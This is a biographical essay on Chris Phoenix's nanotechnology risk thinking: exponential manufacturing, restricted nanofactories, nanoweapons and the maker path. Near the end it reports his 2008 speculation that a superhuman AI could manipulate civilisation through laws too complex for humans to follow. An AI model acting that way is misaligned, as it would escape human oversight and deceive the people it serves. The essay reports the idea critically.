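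Phoenix maintained that the last step to full automation would cut the cost of each feature of a product at least a thousandfold, and that even a year would not be enough time to make policy. The engineer replied that the first self-copying factory would only prove that such a factory was possible. It would copy itself slowly, and its products could not compete with those of dedicated factories until engineers had some experience with it.

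How much delay can Phoenix's argument stand? Going from one factory to a billion takes thirty doublings, whatever the length of each.

| Time to copy a factory with everything it needs | Time from one factory to a billion |
|---|---|
| 15 hours | 19 days |
| 1 day | 30 days |
| 4 days | 4 months |
| 1 month | 2½ years |
| 1 year | 30 years |

If support equipment stretched the copying time from hours to weeks, governments would still have only a couple of years, which is little time to negotiate a treaty. If a complete copy took a year, the technology would spread no faster than many others have. Phoenix and Treder later suggested that a factory and all its infrastructure might double in as little as a few days, but added that without detailed designs this was speculation.

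### Why Phoenix discounted grey goo

Self-copying machinery brings to mind grey goo, a hypothetical disaster in which tiny replicators escape and consume the environment. Drexler had raised this possibility in *Engines of Creation*, before he gave up the idea of assembler swarms. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (*Nanotechnology*, 2004), he and Phoenix argued that exponential manufacturing does not require self-sufficient machines. A tabletop nanofactory can make another nanofactory, but it needs prepared chemicals, power and instructions from outside, so it could not survive in the wild.

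A runaway replicator would need many capabilities that the factory lacks. It would have to move, find raw material, turn it into feedstock and power, and carry a computer large enough to hold its complete blueprint, while staying too small to clean up easily. Someone would have to build one deliberately, and Phoenix saw little reason to, since weapons that do not copy themselves would be easier to make and more effective. He and Drexler ranked these weapons first among the dangers. A large, convenient manufacturing capacity could produce them in huge quantities and set off an unstable arms race.

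This answers the worry about accidents but not about deliberate acts. Phoenix later told GiveWell that somebody would probably try to make grey goo eventually, though he expected other dangers to arrive well before it became realistic. He and Treder named irresponsible hobbyists, apocalyptic sects and blackmailers as possible culprits. They also repeated Freitas's argument that cleaning robots would not need to multiply themselves to stop an outbreak. A cleaning robot spends most of its time searching and finds replicators faster when there are more of them, so a fixed number of robots would remove a constant share of the replicators per hour. The outbreak would shrink as long as that share exceeded the replicators' growth rate.

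### The restricted nanofactory

Within weeks of founding CRN, Phoenix and Treder (2003) proposed in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* to reduce the danger from what people might choose to make by building limits into the machine that makes it. They wanted manufacturing to rely on fairly large, self-contained factories under central control, whose parts would be inert if removed. People could have such factories at home and make goods cheaply, but a factory would build only approved designs or approved types of design. Restricted design software would let users invent freely within those limits. Phoenix and Treder thought a controlled factory would pose "no inherent danger".

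Phoenix told Rawstern that every general-purpose factory must have effective restrictions, because a single unrestricted one, once smuggled across a border, could build as many more as black-market buyers wanted. He also expected governments to ban or control very small products, because if cameras the size of a sand grain cost almost nothing, everyone could spy on everyone else.

The founders saw a difficulty with the central authority too. "Three Systems of Action" (2003) argues that security, trade and easily copied information each call for a different style of administration, and that one organisation trying to handle all three would run into ethical conflicts. The authority would have to handle all three, since a nanofactory design is a commercial product, a computer file and possibly a weapon.

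### Whether the restrictions could hold

Phoenix and Treder returned to the subject in *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, their chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). They ranked two dangers well above the rest: war fought with weapons made in nanofactories, and domination by governments that controlled the technology. They wrote that the probability of at least one of these occurring before 2100 "appears to be high".

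They gave several reasons why Cold War deterrence might not work again. The Cold War had involved two main powers, whereas many countries could join this race. Nuclear programmes are slow, expensive and fairly easy to track, but a nanofactory would be cheap and easy to hide. Countries that could make everything at home would also trade less, and so lose one motive for keeping the peace. They also warned that governments might launch needless pre-emptive attacks if they believed this reasoning and it was wrong.

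The chapter expresses much less confidence in control than the 2003 proposal. Phoenix and Treder wrote that a "starter" nanofactory would be easier to smuggle than a stick of gum. They considered designing new institutions to hold global power without abusing it, or reforming existing ones, and found "serious practical problems" with both. They warned that restrictive policies might provoke a backlash, and that the damage could be worse because people living under the restrictions would have had no practice dealing with hostile uses. Measures against war might lead to dictatorship, and vice versa. In the abstract of their conference talk that year, *Small Machines, Big Choices*, they said only that some form of international regulation "may be required".

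These doubts challenge the central idea of the restricted nanofactory. Most controls are useful even if they sometimes fail, as when a customs service stops most smuggled rifles but not all. But a single unrestricted factory that can copy itself could make the restrictions useless, because of the same exponential growth that makes them seem necessary. The locks would have to withstand every attempt at tampering, in every home, for as long as people used the factories. Whoever built the first nanofactory would also have to adopt the scheme, and no rival could be allowed to develop one without the locks. Neither condition seems achievable for long without the kind of worldwide surveillance that Phoenix and Treder feared. By 2014 Phoenix had also changed his mind about who should develop the technology.

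The 2008 chapter contains a more promising idea. The authorities could keep the nanofactories and distribute ready-made blocks about a thousandth of a millimetre across, with the most dangerous capabilities left out, instead of giving the public locked nanofactories. People would assemble the blocks in simpler machines, which would be quicker, use less energy and make products easier to design. These machines could not make their own blocks, so even a stolen or altered one would depend on the official supply. This would stop private users from copying their machines independently, but it would not restrain a government with its own nanofactory.

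## Return to engineering, and later views on risk and AI

Phoenix returned to programming while he was still CRN's director of research. In October 2008 he talked on the podcast The Future And You about programming he had done with Aubrey de Grey, a British researcher who argues that medicine could repair the damage of ageing. There is no record of what the software did. Phoenix had also spoken at de Grey's third conference on the subject. In the first half of the interview, he discussed replacing human blood with machines, the idea behind the Vasculoid.

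Phoenix had moved on from CRN by June 2012. A profile for The Future And You (2012) lists it among his "previous careers", alongside dyslexia correction, and gives his current projects as a small satellite, health-related electronics, and astronomy hardware and software. GiveWell still used his CRN title in its notes of their 2014 conversation, as did Coefficient Giving, the funder behind the conversation, in *Chris Phoenix, Co-Founder and Director of Research, Center for Responsible Nanotechnology* (2014). The 2012 profile is probably the better guide to how he spent his time, because CRN had never had paid posts and he could keep the title without doing the work.

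The astronomy work was for Southern Stars, a small Californian company that makes the stargazing app SkySafari. Its founder, Tim DeBenedictis, told MacDirectory that Phoenix "owns the firmware" of SkyFi, the company's wireless telescope controller, meaning he was the engineer responsible for its built-in software. DeBenedictis credited him with more than twenty years of such work, starting at Electronics for Imaging. That figure is right only if it includes the years Phoenix spent on dyslexia and nanotechnology.

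### SkyCube

Southern Stars also built SkyCube, a 10-centimetre cube-shaped satellite with three cameras. Members of the public would use their phones to request pictures of the Earth. According to AMSAT-UK's *SkyCube uses Kickstarter for Funding*, a dollar would also buy ten seconds of mission time, long enough to broadcast a message of up to 120 characters. At the end of the mission, a three-metre reflective balloon would inflate, making the satellite visible from the ground and dragging it out of orbit. The company sought $82,500 on Kickstarter in July 2012 and raised $117,000, according to ABC7 News' *SJ startup to launch crowdfunded satellite into space*.

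Phoenix wrote the firmware with Scott Cutler, a volunteer who worked full-time at the chipmaker Nvidia. The code had to time each picture correctly while the satellite tumbled. Phoenix told ABC7 News that the team could not predict the tumble until SkyCube was in space.

A rocket carried SkyCube to the International Space Station on 9 January 2014, and astronauts released it on 28 February. Accounts of what followed differ:

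- DeBenedictis wrote in Sky & Telescope's *Satellite Lost and Found in Space* (2014) that two ground stations picked up a signal on the day of release, but neither could decode a complete packet of data.
- The Space Review's *CubeSats are challenging* reports a signal on 3 and 4 March and the only telemetry, meaning data on the satellite's own condition, on 27 March.
- Kulu, in *SkyCube Spacecraft*, an entry in a database of small satellites, puts the only contacts on 24 March.

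Part of the disagreement is probably over what counts as contact, since a bare radio signal carries no information about the satellite, but that does not explain the difference between 24 and 27 March.

The most likely fault was mechanical. A nylon thread held the solar panels shut, and a heated wire was supposed to cut it. The panels apparently stayed closed over the radio antennas, so ground stations could pick up the satellite's signal only when it happened to be facing the right way. The team could not reproduce the fault on the ground, and DeBenedictis told The Space Review that a radio failure was less likely but possible. Neither explanation involves the firmware, and the telemetry suggests that at least some of the firmware ran in orbit. SkyCube re-entered the atmosphere on 8 November 2014 without sending back any pictures.

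### The argument for a pre-emptive strike

On 20 August 2014, Phoenix spoke to Nick Beckstead, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute. Beckstead was investigating for the Open Philanthropy Project, which looked for causes worth funding, whether molecular manufacturing could cause a global catastrophe. GiveWell's notes are only a summary of the conversation, but they are the fullest record of Phoenix's later views.

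His main worry was still weapons, which nanofactories would let engineers design quickly and produce in rapidly growing numbers. His examples included mosquito-like machines that deliver a deadly substance and objects that concentrate sunlight to alter a local climate.

He thought attacking with such weapons would be much easier than defending against them, because they could be so numerous and varied. This gave him another reason to doubt deterrence, because if weapons and defences kept changing, neither side could be sure an attack would bring ruinous retaliation. A country that expected a rival to gain nanofactories would then have a motive for the kind of pre-emptive attack CRN had warned of. It might destroy the rival's technical base or, short of that, subject the rival to very intrusive surveillance.

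The argument depends heavily on the claim that attack is easier than defence. Phoenix gave reasons for this claim but did not analyse particular weapons and defences, and the notes list the balance between attack and defence among the main uncertainties. The argument is also in tension with his view that a secret state project might give no warning, since a government cannot strike a project it has not noticed. Secrecy would make a well-aimed attack less likely, though it might make a mistaken one more likely if governments acted on suspicion.

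Phoenix hoped the threats might never materialise. Biotechnology has many dangerous uses that nobody has pursued, and petrol might have sounded frightening before people became used to it.

### Why he came to prefer the maker path

Phoenix described two ways the technology might arrive. In one, a government would run a secret programme like the Manhattan Project. It could develop several components at once and design products before it had the means to make them. It would need physicists and chemists, but not famous ones, so outsiders might not notice that they had stopped publishing. He thought such a programme could succeed in as little as ten years.

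The other was the maker path, in which hobbyists and academics would develop the technology gradually and in public. His model was RepRap, a project Adrian Bowyer started in 2005 to build a 3D printer that could print its own plastic parts. Phoenix saw a reasonable chance that, with a similar push, makers could build objects of about a cubic micron (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre) within five years. He thought they would not reach a nanofactory soon, because that would take too much money and coordination.

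He expected makers to start with DNA, because chemists can design its strands to assemble themselves into chosen shapes. He expected them to add tiny motors next. These machines might arrange billions of molecules a second, and the technology might stay at that stage for five to ten years. Even at ten billion molecules a second, arranging the molecules in a gram of glucose would take about 10,000 years, so there would be no danger of mass production.

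Phoenix thought this path was safer because it had no military component, gave society time to adjust and made it less likely that one country would get far ahead. A head start matters more when growth is faster. Ten days' lead means about a thousand times as many factories if their number doubles every day, but only about 2 per cent more if it doubles every year.

The notes call this "a reversal from his previous position". CRN had wanted a single international programme, and in 2001 Phoenix had told Nanotechnology Now that the field could use "maybe a Manhattan Project". The change was less abrupt than it looks, because in the same interview he said that planned approaches generally fail, especially on a large scale, and that he was happy with what basic research and the profit motive had achieved. By October 2008 he was also explaining on The Future And You why molecular manufacturing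 might be impossible to regulate.

Open development could also eventually spread the means of attack. In the early stages it would give an attacker little of use, because the machines would be too slow. But if makers or anyone building on their work produced a nanofactory, the methods would be public. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, the June 2015 overview that followed the conversation, lists the possibility that an individual or small group could cheaply mass-produce weapons. That would be very bad if Phoenix was right that attack is easier than defence. The restricted nanofactory he had once proposed would not prevent it, because people could build from the published designs and leave out the restrictions.

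The maker path would not rule out a state project either, and its openness could start the race Phoenix wanted to avoid. By his own account, makers would lack the resources to build a nanofactory, so a government or a large company would be well placed to finish the work using the makers' published results. He also expected many more people to enter the field once there was a general consensus that the technology was feasible.

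There is a good argument against Phoenix's comparison of the maker path with a secret project. Adam Marblestone, a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who advised the Open Philanthropy Project, told GiveWell that gradual, open development would let policymakers watch for threats and regulate when necessary. But he doubted that a secret project was likely, because no government was known to treat the technology as a priority, and gaps in chemical shipments, funding and researchers' time would be noticeable. A centralised project might also miss the chance discoveries that a young field needs. Drexler, too, thought a secret project implausible at the time. If they were right, it would have been better to compare the maker path with ordinary academic and commercial research.

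Phoenix wanted a funder to begin by bringing experts together to check his analysis and those of others. They would consider whether a state project would probably lead to a devastating war, and whether the technology was too dangerous even for makers to develop. If they favoured the maker path, the funder could hire a biochemist, a mechanical engineer, a condensed-matter physicist and perhaps an industrial designer to design inexpensive kits for hobby groups. It could also pay a research group to study suitable chemistry and nanoscale motors. Consulting the experts first was sensible, since published kits would be hard to withdraw.

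He estimated that the world was spending about $1 million a year on molecular manufacturing, excluding any secret project. The figure is plausible. In *What is a Nanofactory?*, the Nanofactory Collaboration, a research network around Freitas and Merkle, valued its members' time and equipment at about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and $0.8 million from 2008 to 2010. By comparison, the 2015 US federal budget included more than $1.5 billion for nanotechnology as a whole.

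### His forecasts and the field in 2026

In December 2001 Phoenix told Nanotechnology Now that his estimates of when molecular manufacturing would arrive kept getting earlier. A year before, he had expected it in 2010, and he now thought it would be closer to 2008. His next recorded forecast, in The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), was more cautious.

| When he made it | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
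|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Molecular manufacturing by about 2008 | Wrong |
| 2001 | An assembler that copies itself in six to ten years, and a tabletop factory months later | Wrong |
| 2003 | Molecular manufacturing within thirty years, perhaps in ten | Not in ten; the longer limit is 2033 |
| 2014 | A nanofactory in as little as ten years from the start of a state project | No known project |
| 2014 | Cubic-micron building in five years, given a well-planned maker project | No known project on this model |

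The 2014 estimates are harder to judge because they depend on projects that nobody is known to have started, but they were optimistic by the standards of the field. Of the five people GiveWell interviewed, Phoenix and Drexler gave the shortest timelines. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who works with scanning probe microscopes, thought that building small three-dimensional objects atom by atom might be possible in about thirty years, an estimate he called optimistic. Moriarty, who had earlier debated Phoenix in public, accepted that mechanical force could drive the chemistry of single atoms, but not that the method would extend to nearly every material.

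The closest experimental work to Phoenix's fabricator now comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose main papers Freitas and Merkle co-authored. In an ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope, researchers rarely know exactly how the atoms at the tip of the probe are arranged, which makes controlled chemistry difficult. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual setup by making the end of the probe a flat silicon crystal and scattering tall molecules of known structure on the surface facing it. Each molecule serves both as a tip for viewing the crystal and as a tool for changing it. With no voltage applied, the team used these molecules to remove a single chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials.

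The next step was to add atoms. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used tools that each carried a pair of carbon atoms. They cleared two hydrogen atoms from the silicon, moved a tool close enough for a carbon atom to bond there, and pulled the tool away, leaving the pair behind. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The last step of a four-step pattern worked in 27 of 32 attempts. Their largest pattern had 18 carbon atoms.

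In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), Blue, Morin and colleagues also removed silicon atoms. Their first tool produced the intended result only about 40 to 60 per cent of the time, which limited planned sequences to about five operations. They then designed a new tool by replacing a germanium atom with carbon and shortening the molecule's legs, and it removed silicon in all 163 trials.

These results support the first step of Phoenix's argument, that somebody can build a fabricator. The experiment he had cited in 2003 needed injected electrons to trigger the reaction, but here mechanical movement is enough to form the bond. The team still uses voltage to uncap the tools and to prepare the surface for carbon. But Phoenix's fabricator would place up to 1.4 billion atoms, nearly 80 million times as many as the largest carbon pattern. At a 93 per cent success rate per step, a hundred-step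 sequence would finish without a mistake less than once in a thousand attempts. A fabricator would need far fewer errors or a reliable way to correct them. The carbon work also took place at 4 degrees above absolute zero, in equipment well beyond a hobbyist's means.

CBN Nano Technologies is a company laboratory with funding from the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company, and it publishes its methods, so it fits neither of Phoenix's paths. Others are working towards the same goal, including Machine Phase Systems. Its chief scientist, Aru Joy Hill, co-authored the Ottawa papers, according to the Foresight Institute's *Aru Joy Hill*. Still, Ventura's *Engines of Creation at 40* (2026) describes the nanofactory as a long-term goal. Freitas and Merkle's *Nanofactory Roadmap* lists a 2008 research proposal for building one that was published only in 2025.

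### Remarks on artificial intelligence

Phoenix said little about AI in public. In 2001 he told Nanotechnology Now that he expected molecular manufacturing "to enable human-level AI", and that this would probably be its biggest effect. He did not explain the connection, but he may have been thinking of computing power. Drexler had calculated in *Nanosystems* that molecular computers could perform 10^16 instructions a second for each watt.

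Highly capable AI was developed on conventionally manufactured chips, without nanofactories, and researchers now use AI to work with single molecules. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a system from Oak Ridge National Laboratory that can manipulate single molecules to build materials. AI might also help write the design software that Phoenix found lacking in 2001.

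On The Future And You in 2008, he also suggested that a superhuman AI might manipulate civilisation through laws that had become too complicated for people, but not for the AI, to understand. The AI would need no weapons or robots, but it would depend on courts and officials continuing to enforce rules whose effects they could not follow, when they could instead refuse or change the law. In the same interview he suggested that the big changes of the coming decades might arrive as many small ones that most people would not notice. This is closer to the gradual development he favoured in 2014 than to the sudden arrival he had predicted for nanofactories.

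No public statement by Phoenix after August 2014 has turned up, either on molecular manufacturing or on AI.
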